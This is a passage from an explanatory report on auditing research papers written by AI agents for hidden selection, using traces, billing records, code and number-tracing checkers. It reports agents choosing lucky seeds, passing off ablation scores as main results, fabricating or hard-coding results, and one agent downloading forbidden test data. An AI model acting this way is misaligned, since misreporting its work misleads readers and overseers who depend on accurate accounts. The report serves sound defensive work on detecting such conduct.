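| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 47% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30% |

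With the papers alone, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. For post-hoc selection, it flagged 32% of the flawed projects and 25% of the sound ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When it also had the traces and code, it flagged 67% of the flawed projects, but still about a quarter of the sound ones.

The published figures have small inconsistencies that statistical checks are designed to catch. With 100 flawed and 100 sound projects, the rates for data leakage imply an accuracy of 80.5%, not the published 80.0%. Luo and colleagues also report p values below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements in accuracy, but recalculating their test from the table gives about 0.001 for post-hoc selection and 0.002 for benchmark choice. Both improvements are still significant, and neither discrepancy suggests that anything was left out.

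### What a flag is worth

Half of the projects in this experiment were flawed. If flawed projects are rarer in practice, a larger share of the auditor's flags will be false alarms. This would happen, for example, if a journal received 1,000 AI-written papers and 100 of them involved post-hoc selection.

| | Paper alone | With traces and code |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed projects flagged, of 100 | 32 | 67 |
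| Sound projects flagged, of 900 | 225 | 243 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 22% |
| Share of unflagged projects that are flawed | 9% | 5% |

Before the audit, each paper has a 10% chance of being flawed. A paper-only audit raises this to 12% for a flagged paper and lowers it to 9% for an unflagged one, so the journal learns almost nothing. Auditing the full record is more useful for deciding which papers to examine first, but nearly four out of five of its flags are still wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the auditor would have to reduce its false positive rate from 27% to about 7% without missing more flawed projects. If half of all submissions were flawed, 56% of paper-only flags and 71% of full-record flags would be correct.

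### How far the result carries over

Luo and colleagues found too few natural cases of data leakage and metric misuse, so they inserted these flaws by hand. To create leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the traces to match. They do not mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, the paper-only auditor had nothing to find, and its poor score on leakage follows from the experiment's design. The edited traces may also have been easier or harder to interpret than traces from a project where the flaw arose naturally.

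The figures for post-hoc selection may depend less on inserted flaws, but the published prompt explains post-hoc selection and then asks whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received this version, it may sometimes have answered the wrong question, and a corrected prompt might give better results.

The experiment also covers only two systems, and its auditor is an old model. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested newer models on a different task, which was to find faults in code. In one test, an auditor using GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 61.7% of defective scientific programs and 19.8% of correct ones after a single reading. If one program in ten were defective, 26% of this auditor's flags would be correct, not much more than the 22% for Luo and colleagues' auditor with full records.

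Dong also found that the auditor flagged fewer programs, both correct and defective, when its instructions focused on the step under review instead of the whole problem. Over eight readings, the share of correct programs flagged fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, and the share of defective programs flagged fell from 87.7% to 72.8%. Luo and colleagues' rates are therefore specific to their model and prompts.

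A better model might infer more from the indirect signs in a paper, but no model can tell apart two research histories that produced the same text. Developers who want to catch selective reporting therefore give their auditors more than the paper. The reviewer in *ARIS* (2026) compares the manuscript with raw result and configuration files to check whether an agent reported only its best seed, and the audit agents in *DiscoveryAgent* work from structured records of the research.

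## How do logs and code reveal unreported runs?

An auditor with the full record can list everything the agent ran and check whether the paper accounts for it. The auditing model that Luo and colleagues tested did better with logs and code, but it received all the files in one prompt and gave a single verdict. A slower procedure goes run by run, so other people can check each finding:

1. List every run, using several sources.
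2. Group the runs by the question they tested.
3. Match each run to a claim in the paper or to a sentence that discloses it.
4. Sort the unmatched runs into innocent and consequential ones.
5. Follow each consequential run forward to the decisions it influenced.

### Listing every run

Each source misses some runs, so the auditor has to combine them.

| Source | What it contains | What it can miss |
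|---|---|---|
| Trace | Commands, printed output and the agent's comments, in order | Runs that a script started, or that belong to another session |
| Result files | Scores and saved models | Crashed runs, and results that a later run overwrote |
| Experiment tracker (software that logs each run's settings and scores) | Seeds, settings and training curves | Runs for which the agent switched logging off |
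| Version history | The code as it stood at each commit | Changes the agent never committed, and commits it discarded |
| Job and billing records | Start time, duration and machine for each job | Scores, and how many runs a job contained |

Job and billing records are a good starting point because the computing provider usually writes them, so the agent has less opportunity to alter them. If they show twelve jobs and the tracker shows nine runs, the auditor has three jobs to explain. A gap in file numbering is another clue, as when a folder contains run_5 and run_7 but no run_6. Git normally keeps discarded commits for some weeks on the machine where the agent worked, but a published copy of the project does not include them.

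The trace may be incomplete. In their reporting checklist, Ding and colleagues do not accept screenshots or selected transcripts as a trace. Whoever selects the transcripts can leave out the same runs that the paper leaves out.

The number of commands in a log can differ from the number of runs. The log that Viswanathan and colleagues published contains 387 shell commands. They classified 24 as runs of empirical checks and another 153 as calls to Python, which could include anything from a quick calculation to an experiment. An auditor would have to open the Python calls to see which were experiments. Counting commands can also miss runs, because one command can start a script that trains fifty models.

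### From runs to claims

An auditor groups runs before matching them because runs with different names may have tested the same thing. In a genomics study in *DiscoveryAgent*, the research system examined whether a certain class of genes contains more potential drug targets than others. In one round, it used several definitions of "druggable". The researchers later repeated the analysis with one fixed definition and adjusted for how much was already known about each gene. Only the association with small-molecule drugs held up. An auditor would put all the original definitions in one group, since each gave the system another chance of a positive result.

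A disclosure covers only the runs it describes. "We tuned the learning rate" accounts for runs with different learning rates, but not for five extra runs with different seeds. An astronomy study in the same paper gives fuller totals. The system trained 190 model configurations and compared 125 of them in its final round. The paper describes two of the best in detail. These runs are disclosed, though an auditor could still ask why 65 configurations did not reach the final comparison.

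Leaving a run out of the paper is acceptable if the run provides no evidence about any of the paper's claims and did not influence them. The auditor should judge this from the run's output, not from a label such as "debug".

An auditor follows a run forward by checking what the agent wrote next, which lines of code it changed, and which files later runs loaded. DiscoveryAgent's developers did this when an audit agent found that a protein model relied on cached predictions. The audit agent traced the cache to a download of held-out test data, which the system had been told to avoid, and identified the round in which the download happened. Because any later work could have depended on that data, the developers returned to the checkpoint from the end of Round 5, tightened the restrictions on files and downloads, and reran the later rounds.

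Researchers can also do the matching themselves before they publish. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka released three files with their study of repeated agent runs: a table with one row per run, a ledger comparing every count in the paper with the runs, and a list of the commands that reproduce each main claim. They did not release the 43 GB of logs and container files, so outsiders can check the paper against the ledger but can't fully verify the ledger itself.

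### An invented example

In an invented example, an agent tests a new way of augmenting training images, which swaps patches between images at a chosen rate and then matches their colours. The agent's paper reports test accuracies of 79.1% for the baseline, 81.2% for the new method, and 79.9% for the method without colour matching. It claims that the method adds 2.1 points, 1.3 of them from colour matching. It gives the swap rate as 0.3 and mentions no other runs.

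The billing records show twelve jobs, the trace shows eleven launches, the tracker has nine runs, and the results folder has eight files. Together they give this list:

| Run | What it tested | Test accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smoke test on 100 images | 12.0% | Innocent |
| 2 | Baseline with a wrong file path | Crashed | Innocent |
| 3 | Baseline, seed 1 | 79.1% | Reported |
| 4 | New learning-rate schedule, seed 1 | 78.9% | Influenced the topic |
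| 5 | Swap rate 0.1, seed 1 | 79.4% | Influenced the swap rate |
| 6 | Swap rate 0.3, seed 1 | 80.1% | Influenced the swap rate; evidence about the gain |
| 7 | Swap rate 0.5, seed 1 | 79.6% | Influenced the swap rate |
| 8 | Swap rate 0.3, seed 2 | 81.2% | Reported |
| 9 | Swap rate 0.3, seed 3 | 78.8% | Evidence against the gain |
| 10 | Unknown; the job lasted 41 minutes | Unknown | Unresolved |
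| 11 | Baseline, seed 2 | 80.4% | Evidence against the gain |
| 12 | Swap rate 0.3 without colour matching, seed 2 | 79.9% | Reported |

The auditor first notices that the baseline's result file contains 80.4%, while the paper gives 79.1%. The tracker shows that run 3 scored 79.1% and that run 11 later replaced this result with its own 80.4% by writing to the same file. Someone who checked only that file might wrongly conclude that the agent had made up the lower number.

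Runs 6, 8 and 9 used the same method and settings with different seeds, and they average 80.0%. The two baseline runs average 79.8%. The gain is therefore about 0.3 points instead of 2.1, and five runs are too few to tell whether the smaller gain is real.

The missing runs also weaken the claim about colour matching, although the agent reported its only run without colour matching. Scores for the full method differ by up to 2.4 points between seeds, so a 1.3-point difference between two single runs could easily be chance.

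The auditor then follows the runs in order and finds that the agent chose the swap rate by comparing test scores from runs 5 to 7, when it should have used validation data. This seems to have done little harm, since runs 8 and 9 came after the choice and also average 80.0%. The choice of seed mattered more. After run 9, the agent wrote that it would "use seed 2 from here on", and the paper gives only seed 2's score for the new method. For the baseline, it gives only seed 1's score, the lower of the two.

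The failed learning-rate schedule in run 4 is an abandoned branch, but it does not affect the paper's claims about augmentation.

Run 10 appears only in the billing records. It lasted about as long as a full training run, so the auditor should not assume that it crashed. To raise the average gain to the 2.1 points that the paper claims, run 10 would have to be a baseline run that scored 74.3% or a run of the new method that scored 87.3%. Both scores are far outside the range of the other full runs, so the auditor can list the run as unresolved and still conclude that the paper overstates the gain.

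### Signs in the code

Code can reveal a search even if the results are gone. This invented script contains several signs at once:

```
best = 0
for seed in range(20):
    model = train(settings, seed)
    score = accuracy(model, test_set)
    if score > best:
        best = score
        save("results.json", score, seed)
```

Suppose a script trains twenty models and keeps the highest test-set score. Selecting on the test set inflates the result. The script also saves to the same file each time, so the folder ends up with one result and no trace of the other nineteen models. The billing records will show one job, but if each model takes 40 minutes to train, that job will have lasted more than 13 hours.

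The same loop would be ordinary model selection if it used `validation_set` instead of `test_set`, so the auditor has to check which data the selection step uses. This can take some work when the variable has a neutral name such as `eval_data`, or when selection and evaluation are in different files.

Changed settings are a weaker sign of unreported runs. If the final script uses seed 13 where the template had seed 0, or a learning rate of 0.00037 where the default was 0.001, the agent may have tried other values and kept the best. It may also have copied the value from a published method. The version history can help show which happened. For example, if the seed changed from 0 to 13 just after a long job ended, the first explanation is more likely.

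A script shows only what the agent could have run. The agent might never have executed the loop above, or the loop might have crashed on the third seed. Job durations and printed output can show whether the loop ran and how far it got.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, searched for mismatches between reports and code in 96 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on published AI models. Three authors confirmed each problem by hand, and 28 projects had at least one. In ten, the code did something substantially different from the method in the report. Four had settings that did not match the report, and one had results written directly into the code. Seven exposed test data or labels during training, tuning or the choice of seed. These seven come closest to hidden selection, but the count does not separate choosing a lucky seed from training on the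 test data.

Rerunning the code would not have exposed all of these problems. The reported numbers could be reproduced in 33 projects, but in eight of those projects the code did not match the report. A script that keeps the best of twenty fixed seeds will usually produce the same best score when rerun.

Shen and colleagues also compared how well three automated auditors, all using GPT-5.4, found projects with such mismatches. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

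| Auditor | Flawed projects flagged, of 28 | Sound projects flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent, their own system | 23 | 16 |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 19 | 47 |
| An adapted version of Luo and colleagues' auditor | 28 | 66 |

The adapted auditor caught every flawed project by flagging almost everything. ReAgent first turns each claim into a structured entry with its method, dataset, settings and reported result, then looks for the code behind that entry, which may explain why it raised fewer false alarms. But like number-matching software, it starts from the claims, so it is better suited to finding unsupported statements than runs the report never mentions.

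### Reading a long trace

In a long trace, a claim may be hundreds of steps away from the run that contradicts it. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor designed for this problem. One model reads the trace segment by segment and keeps a notebook of the task's goals, its constraints and the experimental results so far. It compares each new plan, experiment, claim and use of a source with the notebook and flags possible violations of research integrity. A second model, from a different developer, checks each flagged violation against the trace and then searches for any the first missed. Ordinary software ensures that the first model covers every segment and that the cited passages exist.

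Siow and colleagues tested the auditor on 60 traces, averaging 797 steps, that 17 AI researchers had annotated. Of the violations the auditor reported, 87% matched one the annotators had marked (its *precision*), and it found 83% of the violations they had marked (its *recall*, or true positive rate). Siow and colleagues used another model to match the auditor's findings to the annotations.

The search for missed violations made a large difference. Without it, recall was only 39%, with 93% precision. But a second search could not replace the systematic reading. In a version with a cheaper second model, recall was about 54% with both models and 23% with the cheaper model alone. An auditor should therefore expect one careful pass to miss a lot and plan a second pass only to find violations the first one missed.

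Siow and colleagues applied the auditor to 300 unannotated traces from six combinations of agent software and model, and it flagged 3,964 violations. Manipulated reporting and inflated contributions made up 57.6% of them. Both categories cover more than omitted runs, so this figure is not a rate of unreported experiments. The setting was also unusually permissive, with held-out test files accessible and time limits unenforced, because the researchers wanted to see whether the agents would break the rules.

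### Errors inserted into DiscoveryAgent's claims

Finding a missing run also depends on how the system organised its files. DiscoveryAgent divides a project into rounds, each testing one hypothesis, and divides each round into queries, each a single task for a specialised agent. After every query, it saves the agents' conversations, intermediate results, the report so far and the settings, along with a readable summary. Git stores the code and data, and each commit includes its round and query number. An audit agent can therefore trace a claim to the query that produced it and read the code as it stood then. In its read-only form, the audit agent can search these files but cannot change them or rerun the research.

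The developers tested this with a project on classifying variable stars. They took 50 claims from each of three final reports, written by DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos (another AI scientist system) and a general coding agent that was repeatedly prompted to continue. They then had Claude models falsify 25 of each system's claims, and repeated this with five different random selections. Some falsified claims had an altered number or sample size, and others overstated an effect, misdescribed the method or left out a limitation. GPT-5.6 models audited the claims, labelling each as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

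When GPT-5.6 Sol audited claims using DiscoveryAgent's records, its F1 score was 0.965. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and one missed error plus one false alarm among the 50 claims would give 0.96. Sol scored lower on the traces from Kosmos and the coding agent, and the scores of the smaller models, Terra and Luna, dropped further on those traces. With only the reports, Sol scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so Sol must have missed most of the errors when it didn't have the traces.

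The other two systems had also kept the relevant evidence, but it was harder to find. Kosmos had stored its work in 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files. One falsified claim gave the share of stars with measurements in a particular colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only 3 of 6 auditors caught it. The dataset summary only pointed to the file containing the true figure. Another claim gave the rate at which the classifier confused two rare types of star as 34% instead of 43%. Only 5 of 9 auditors caught it, because the correct value was in a notebook's output and not in the main results table.

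The coding agent had left a single working folder that grew throughout the project. The agent's report warned that it had used the same validation set both to choose its model and to evaluate it. When the researchers deleted this warning, all three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was spread across several experiments. Of the missed errors the paper describes, this one is most relevant to hidden selection, because readers lost the warning that the score might be inflated.

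These results apply only partly to unreported runs, because an omitted run, unlike a falsified claim, gives the auditor no statement to look up. Finding scattered evidence helps with both tasks, so well-organised checkpoints should make omissions easier to detect too, but the F1 of 0.965 is not an estimate of how many omissions an auditor would find.

The comparison between systems also calls for caution because it covers only one research task and DiscoveryAgent's developers were evaluating their own system. The inserted errors varied in difficulty across the three reports, but DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage when the developers compared errors of similar difficulty.

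### People with and without an audit agent

The same team tested whether audit agents help people. They generated a paper from an unfinished DiscoveryAgent project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or logs, leaving out candidates that were too easy to spot or almost impossible to find within an hour. Eight people then had an hour each to look for problems. Four had the paper and the code and could not use AI tools. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

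| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 | 1.6 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Share of reported problems that matched | 4.8% | 42.4% | 8.9 |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 | 14 |

The paper says in one place that people with audit agents did nine times as well and in another that they found 14 times as many errors. Both figures come from the same counts: 14 matches with audit agents and one without. The ratio of 14 compares errors found per person. The ratio of about nine compares the share of reported problems that matched, and it is lower because the group with audit agents also reported more problems.

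Both ratios depend on a single success in the group without audit agents. If that group had matched one more of its 21 reported problems, both ratios would have halved. The group with audit agents also had a more detailed record, so the study can't show whether checkpoints would help people who search them by hand, or whether an ordinary coding agent with only the paper and code would have done as well.

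Even with an audit agent, people found on average only about a tenth of the inserted errors. Reported problems that did not match an inserted error may still have been real, because an agent-written paper can contain errors of its own. In one session, the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The agent then withdrew the objection because it had confused two different quantities.

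### When the files are missing

Auditors often can't complete the first step of the procedure. Shen and colleagues started with 188 AutoSOTA projects and had to exclude 92. Of these, 79 had an unavailable dataset or saved model, ten had no source code, and three had no report. They classed these projects as unverifiable rather than inconsistent.

The Agents4Science conference, where AI systems were the main authors, had an AI agent audit the code of submissions. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Trehan and Chopra mention that their paper on the failed jailbreak detector passed the code audit. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), which Claude Code wrote about another submission, illustrates what can be missing. That submission described BadScientist, a system that writes fabricated papers to see whether AI reviewers will accept them.

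The audit found complete code for generating papers and reviews, and the code matched the paper's description. But the results folder contained only a note linking to an outside website. The submission lacked the generated papers, the raw reviews, a script for calculating the reported acceptance rates, and a version history showing when the experiments took place. The auditor rated it high risk and recommended asking for the raw outputs, timestamps and logs.

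It also recommended asking for the language model provider's bills to verify the scale of the experiment. The design called for 25 ideas, six strategies and four papers for each combination, or 600 papers. A bill much larger than 600 papers would require could mean that the team ran the experiment several times and reported one version, while a much smaller bill could mean that it never generated all 600. The code alone can't show which of these happened.

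The auditor wrongly claimed that the models named in the code, including GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, did not exist, and suggested that nobody could reproduce the work. OpenAI had released all three by the date of the audit, October 14, 2025. The auditor had relied on outdated knowledge, and it rated this objection "critical", the same rating it gave the missing results.

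## Can a reported number be traced to the run that produced it?

To check a paper's claims against its runs, an auditor has to know which run produced each number. A paper can report a score from an abandoned branch as the result of the method the agent finally chose. An auditor who only searches the run records for that score will find it and accept the result.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports a case like this in The AI Scientist v2. The researchers gave five systems, including their own, a set of optimisation problems from computer systems research. They reran each final program and compared its score with the one in the paper the system had written. In a project about placing language models on GPUs, the final program scored 22.79, but the system's paper reported 25.39. The higher score came from an ablation. The writing agent had received a summary of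 that ablation along with those of the main experiments.

Seven of the 12 papers by The AI Scientist v2 failed this check, four of them because the reported score came from a different experiment. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but in one of the four the error made the result look worse, because the reported score was 4.7% too low on a task where higher is better. Meng and colleagues had rewritten many of the system's prompts to suit these tasks, so the failure rate may be different when the system does its usual machine-learning work.

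### Matching a number to a result file

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker to trace where each number came from. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so anyone who reruns it gets the same results.

The checker first collects numerical claims from the paper's LaTeX source. It takes numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent, except those with only one significant digit, which would match too many unrelated values. It skips other whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It stores each claim with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters in a paragraph, or the row label, column header and caption in a table.

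Next, the checker indexes the numbers in machine-written result files, such as JSON files, CSV tables and logs. It stores each number with words from the file path and from the key, column header or log line. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because a number can appear there without an experiment having produced it. It also sets aside long arrays and large tables as bulk data, since summary figures rarely come from them.

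A claim with value *v* and *d* decimal places matches an entry with value *u* if *u* rounds to *v*:

|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages the checker also tries 100*u*, so that 0.0804 in a file matches 8.04% in the paper.

A plain value search would stop here. The checker goes on to compare the words around the claim, *C*, with the words attached to the entry, *E*:

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

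The top of the fraction counts the shared words. The bottom lowers the score of long, generic contexts, which share a few words with almost anything. If the claim has six words and the entry has five, and they share three, the score is 3/√(8 × 6), or 0.43. If they share only one, it is 1/√(10 × 6), or 0.13. The claim's score, *S*, is the highest *s* among its matching entries outside the bulk data.

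A high score can still be a coincidence, especially in a file full of similar results. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten *decoys*, false values that lie 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units above and below the real one in its last decimal place. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. Each keeps the claim's original words. The checker then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least *S*) / (1 + number of decoys)

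If no decoy scores as high as the real value, *p* is 1/11, or 0.09. If one does, *p* is 0.18. There are three possible verdicts:

- *Certified*: *S* is at least 0.12 and *p* is at most 0.1, so the real value has to beat all ten decoys.
- *Unattributed*: a matching value exists, but it fails at least one of these tests.
- *Untraced*: no value outside the bulk data matches.

The entropy and encoder results mentioned earlier show how this works.

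| | Half-chain entropy, 0.8749 | Encoder result, 0.1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 24 |
| Best match | 0.87487, under "half_chain_entropy_bits" | A setting in a training configuration |
| Context score | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Verdict | Certified | Unattributed |

No decoy scored as high as the real entropy value. A value search would have accepted both numbers and found more matches for the wrong one. However, the encoder result missed the threshold by only 0.01, so a slightly different sentence might have passed the context test, and the outcome would then have depended on the decoy comparison.

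### Real numbers in the wrong place

To test the checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 claims from 18 sampled submissions to the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. The annotators did not see the checker's verdicts. They found that 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they judged 158 traceable to the result the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and six were not in the files.

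Misattribution therefore accounts for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%. The sample contained more certified claims than an ordinary paper would, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. The misattributed numbers came from many kinds of places:

| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from a different ablation |
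| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The unconstrained baseline |
| A mean relative error over three seeds | A single seed, or an absolute error |
| An error of 0.144 for the control | Another arm of the experiment |
| A 1.57-fold overhead in quantum gates | A log line saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |

An agent gains nothing by copying a number from a timer, so some of these are probably accidents. Presenting a single seed's score as a mean is more worrying because it hides how the other seeds did. The labels do not record whether the agent chose the seed with the best score.

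Some of the six missing numbers were quoted from earlier papers, and others appear to be values that the agent calculated while writing and never saved. These are not clear cases of fabrication either.

Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 claims they both labelled, after the first annotator had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, five changed, all towards "wrong source", so misattribution may be slightly more common than the counts show. The counts all come from one benchmark, and agents on other tasks may invent more of their numbers.

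### What a match or a failed match means

The labelled claims allow a direct comparison of four ways to check a number. The language model was Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same labelling guide, text and three best-matching entries as the annotators. Its count of traceable claims is calculated from the published rate.

| Method | Traceable claims accepted, of 158 | Unsupported claims accepted, of 53 |
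|---|---|---|
| Value search | 158 | 50 |
| Value search and context score | 95 | 8 |
| Full checker, with decoys | 78 | 7 |
| Language model | 150 | 19 |

The value search passed 87% of the unsupported numbers in one part of the sample and 95% in the other. The full checker certified 85 claims, of which 78 were traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%).

In this sample, where invented numbers were rare, the decoys seem to do harm, since they removed 17 traceable claims and only one unsupported one. They help the checker reject invented numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave it values they knew to be false, the context score alone certified 18.9% of them, and the full checker certified 1.3%.

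Because the checker is this cautious, it would certify only about 23% of the claims in an ordinary paper, and about a third of the traceable ones. In the part of the sample that the team held back for a final test, about 69% of all claims were traceable, including 95% of the certified claims and 57% of the uncertified ones. In the other part, 72% of the uncertified claims were traceable. A certificate is therefore strong evidence that a number is traceable, but a failed match is only weak evidence of a problem and no basis for an accusation.

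Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable claims that the checker missed. In 13 cases, the checker had found the right entry, but the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words lowered the score to just below the threshold. In six, neighbouring values in a dense grid of results fitted the claim equally well. In the remaining 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one.

The language model had the opposite weakness. It recognised nearly all the traceable claims and rejected all six numbers that were missing from the files, but it wrongly accepted 19 others, all of them real numbers from the wrong source. This kind of error matters most when detecting abandoned branches.

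The checker and the language model work well together. Both accepted 52 of the 129 claims that the team had not used for tuning, and 51 of those 52 were traceable. An auditor could let the checker certify what it can, then use the language model to sort the remaining claims for a person to review. Of the remaining claims that the model labeled traceable, 80% were.

### Differences between agents and between judges

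Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's 135 submissions. Most of the 36 they left out had very large files. The checker certified an average of 76% of the claims in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the other seven agents, the average was between 8% and 17%.

They attribute this gap to the agents' reporting rather than to Sol's files being easier to match, because the checker found similar shares of the traceable claims for Sol (50%) and for the other agents (49%). But they drew about 40% of the labelled sample from certified claims, which pushes these two shares towards each other. The averages also suggest that the checker finds a larger share of Sol's traceable claims. If 63% of Sol's claims are certified and about 92% of those are traceable, that share is at least 58%, compared with about a third overall. Some of the gap may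 therefore come from clearer labels in Sol's result files.

The benchmark's official judge gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers nearly the same integrity scores as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria to each submission, so it covered only a few headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reports its headline results correctly and is less careful with the rest. They treat this as a hypothesis because they read only 14 of its uncertified claims. Some of those were traceable after all, and others were values the agent had calculated while writing.

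The team's second judge was based on Claude Opus 5.5 and used the official rubric and grading code. It passed 12 of the 30 regraded submissions, while the official judge passed six. The judges disagreed about eight submissions, although each was highly consistent when it repeated its own grading. Both found the fewest failures in submissions by OpenAI's models and the most in those by open-weight models. The judges ran in different software with different access to files, and nobody settled the disputed criteria, so we don't know which judge was more accurate. A dispute about a single number is easier to resolve, because the checker reports the file entry it matched.

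### When the paper names its source

Most papers do not name the source of a number, so the checker has to guess it from nearby words. When a paper does name a source, *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) uses a stricter rule. If a row in the report cites a log file, every number in that row must appear in that file. A mean and its standard deviation must also appear on the same logged line, which would expose a mean from one experiment paired with a standard deviation from another.

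The number checks raised two false alarms among 289 decimals in a test on 18 completed projects that the developers had not used to design the rules. One was a midpoint that a script had calculated but not printed, and the other was a value from the input data. None of the projects contained the flaws that the test was meant to provoke, so the test does not show how many real errors the rules would catch.

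ScientistOne's writing agent labels each number with a line of the experiment log. A program then compares the two, and 627 of 639 numbers passed. But the program accepts differences of up to 5%, so an accuracy of 81.2% would match a logged value of 79.1%. The check could therefore miss a swap between two runs with similar results.

### FabScore

A result file can also be wrong. If a script writes an invented accuracy to a clearly labelled file, the checker will certify it, because the number is exactly where the paper implies. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FabScore*, describe an auditor that reads and runs the code as well:

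1. A coding agent extracts the numerical results from the paper's tables and results section, along with its figures.
2. It compares each claim with the code, data and logs, and settles those that it can.
3. For the rest, it runs the relevant code.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
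|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or a run supports the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The auditor could not decide | 28.8% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different experiment | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported number conflicts with the code's output | 3.0% |

The three kinds of fabrication together make up 21.2% of all claims, or about 30% of the claims the auditor could decide. In nearly half of the experiment fabrications, hard-coded or simulated values replaced part of the experiment.

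The auditor's instructions define result fabrication broadly, so it includes a number that a run did produce but that was taken from a different model or run. The score of 25.39 from the ablation would count. In 86% of the result fabrications, the number conflicted with a stored log or another file. The 21.2% therefore includes misattributed numbers and misdescribed experiments, and is not the share of numbers that agents made up.

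The rate also depends on which papers the researchers chose. It was 0.4% for papers by the FARS system and 53.6% for papers by another system, MLR-Agent. More than half of the claims came from Agents4Science conference submissions, which people had also worked on.

Six AI researchers checked the 144 claims that FabScore flagged in 30 papers and confirmed that 142 (98.6%) were fabricated. They did not look for fabrications that it had missed. However, a second version, which used Codex instead of Claude Code, flagged 337 claims in the same papers, and the researchers confirmed 270. If the two versions counted claims in the same way, the papers contained at least 270 fabrications, and the Claude Code version found at most 53% of them.

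### Runs that no claim mentions

FabScore and the checker both start from the paper's claims, so neither examines a run that no claim mentions. In the invented image-classifier project with twelve runs, both tools could approve all three reported accuracies without examining the second baseline run or the third seed of the new method, which contradict the reported gain.

This may also affect how often judges find selective reporting. On the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the official judge recorded failures on 52% of the criteria about agreement between paper and code, 38% of those about tracing numbers, and only 5% of those about selective reporting. We can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the agents seldom reported selectively or the judge seldom noticed missing runs.

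Traced claims are still useful for finding unreported runs, because they show which runs the auditor can cross off the full list:

candidates for review = all runs − (runs behind traced claims ∪ runs that the paper discloses)

| Step in the invented project | Runs left |
|---|---|
| List every run | 1 to 12 |
| Remove the runs behind the three reported accuracies (3, 8 and 12) | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 |
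| Remove runs that the paper discloses in words (none) | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 |
| Check the output and remove the smoke test and the crash (1 and 2) | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 |

The seven remaining runs include both results that contradict the paper and the job with no surviving record. The auditor still has to decide which of the seven matter.

Tracing a claim to the wrong run is worse here than failing to trace it. If the checker fails to trace a claim, a reported run stays on the list of possibly unreported runs and wastes some of the reviewer's time. If it traces the claim to the wrong run, that run is dropped from the list and nobody looks at it. A strict checker with low coverage is therefore better for this purpose than a lenient one, provided that someone reviews the uncertified claims before treating their runs as unreported.

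The checker also matches numbers to file entries, which are not always single runs. If a claim matches an average in a summary file, the auditor has to find out which runs were averaged. If the agent trained five seeds and averaged three, the auditor should cross only those three off the list. Likewise, if a run has two metrics and the paper reports one, the auditor should cross off only that metric.

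Some record formats would make it easier to subtract the reported experiments from the full list. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) builds on a format that links each claim to its experiments and results and records abandoned directions separately. An auditor could remove the linked experiments from the list without comparing words or values, but would still need job or billing records to find runs the agent never recorded.

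## Can running the agent again expose a hidden search?

The audits described so far need files from the original project. If the agent overwrote its results, or the operator kept only the final analysis, an auditor may still be able to run the agent again. Unlike a human analyst, who cannot forget the data, the agent can start a new session with no memory of the last one. The auditor can give it the same task with slightly different data and see whether it chooses the same analysis.

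*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) turned this idea into a statistical method. The method estimates how strongly the agent's choice of analysis depended on the results and corrects the reported p value for that dependence. It does not recover the runs that the agent left out, so it also works in the forking-paths case, where even a complete log would show no omitted runs.

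### The agent as a random selection rule

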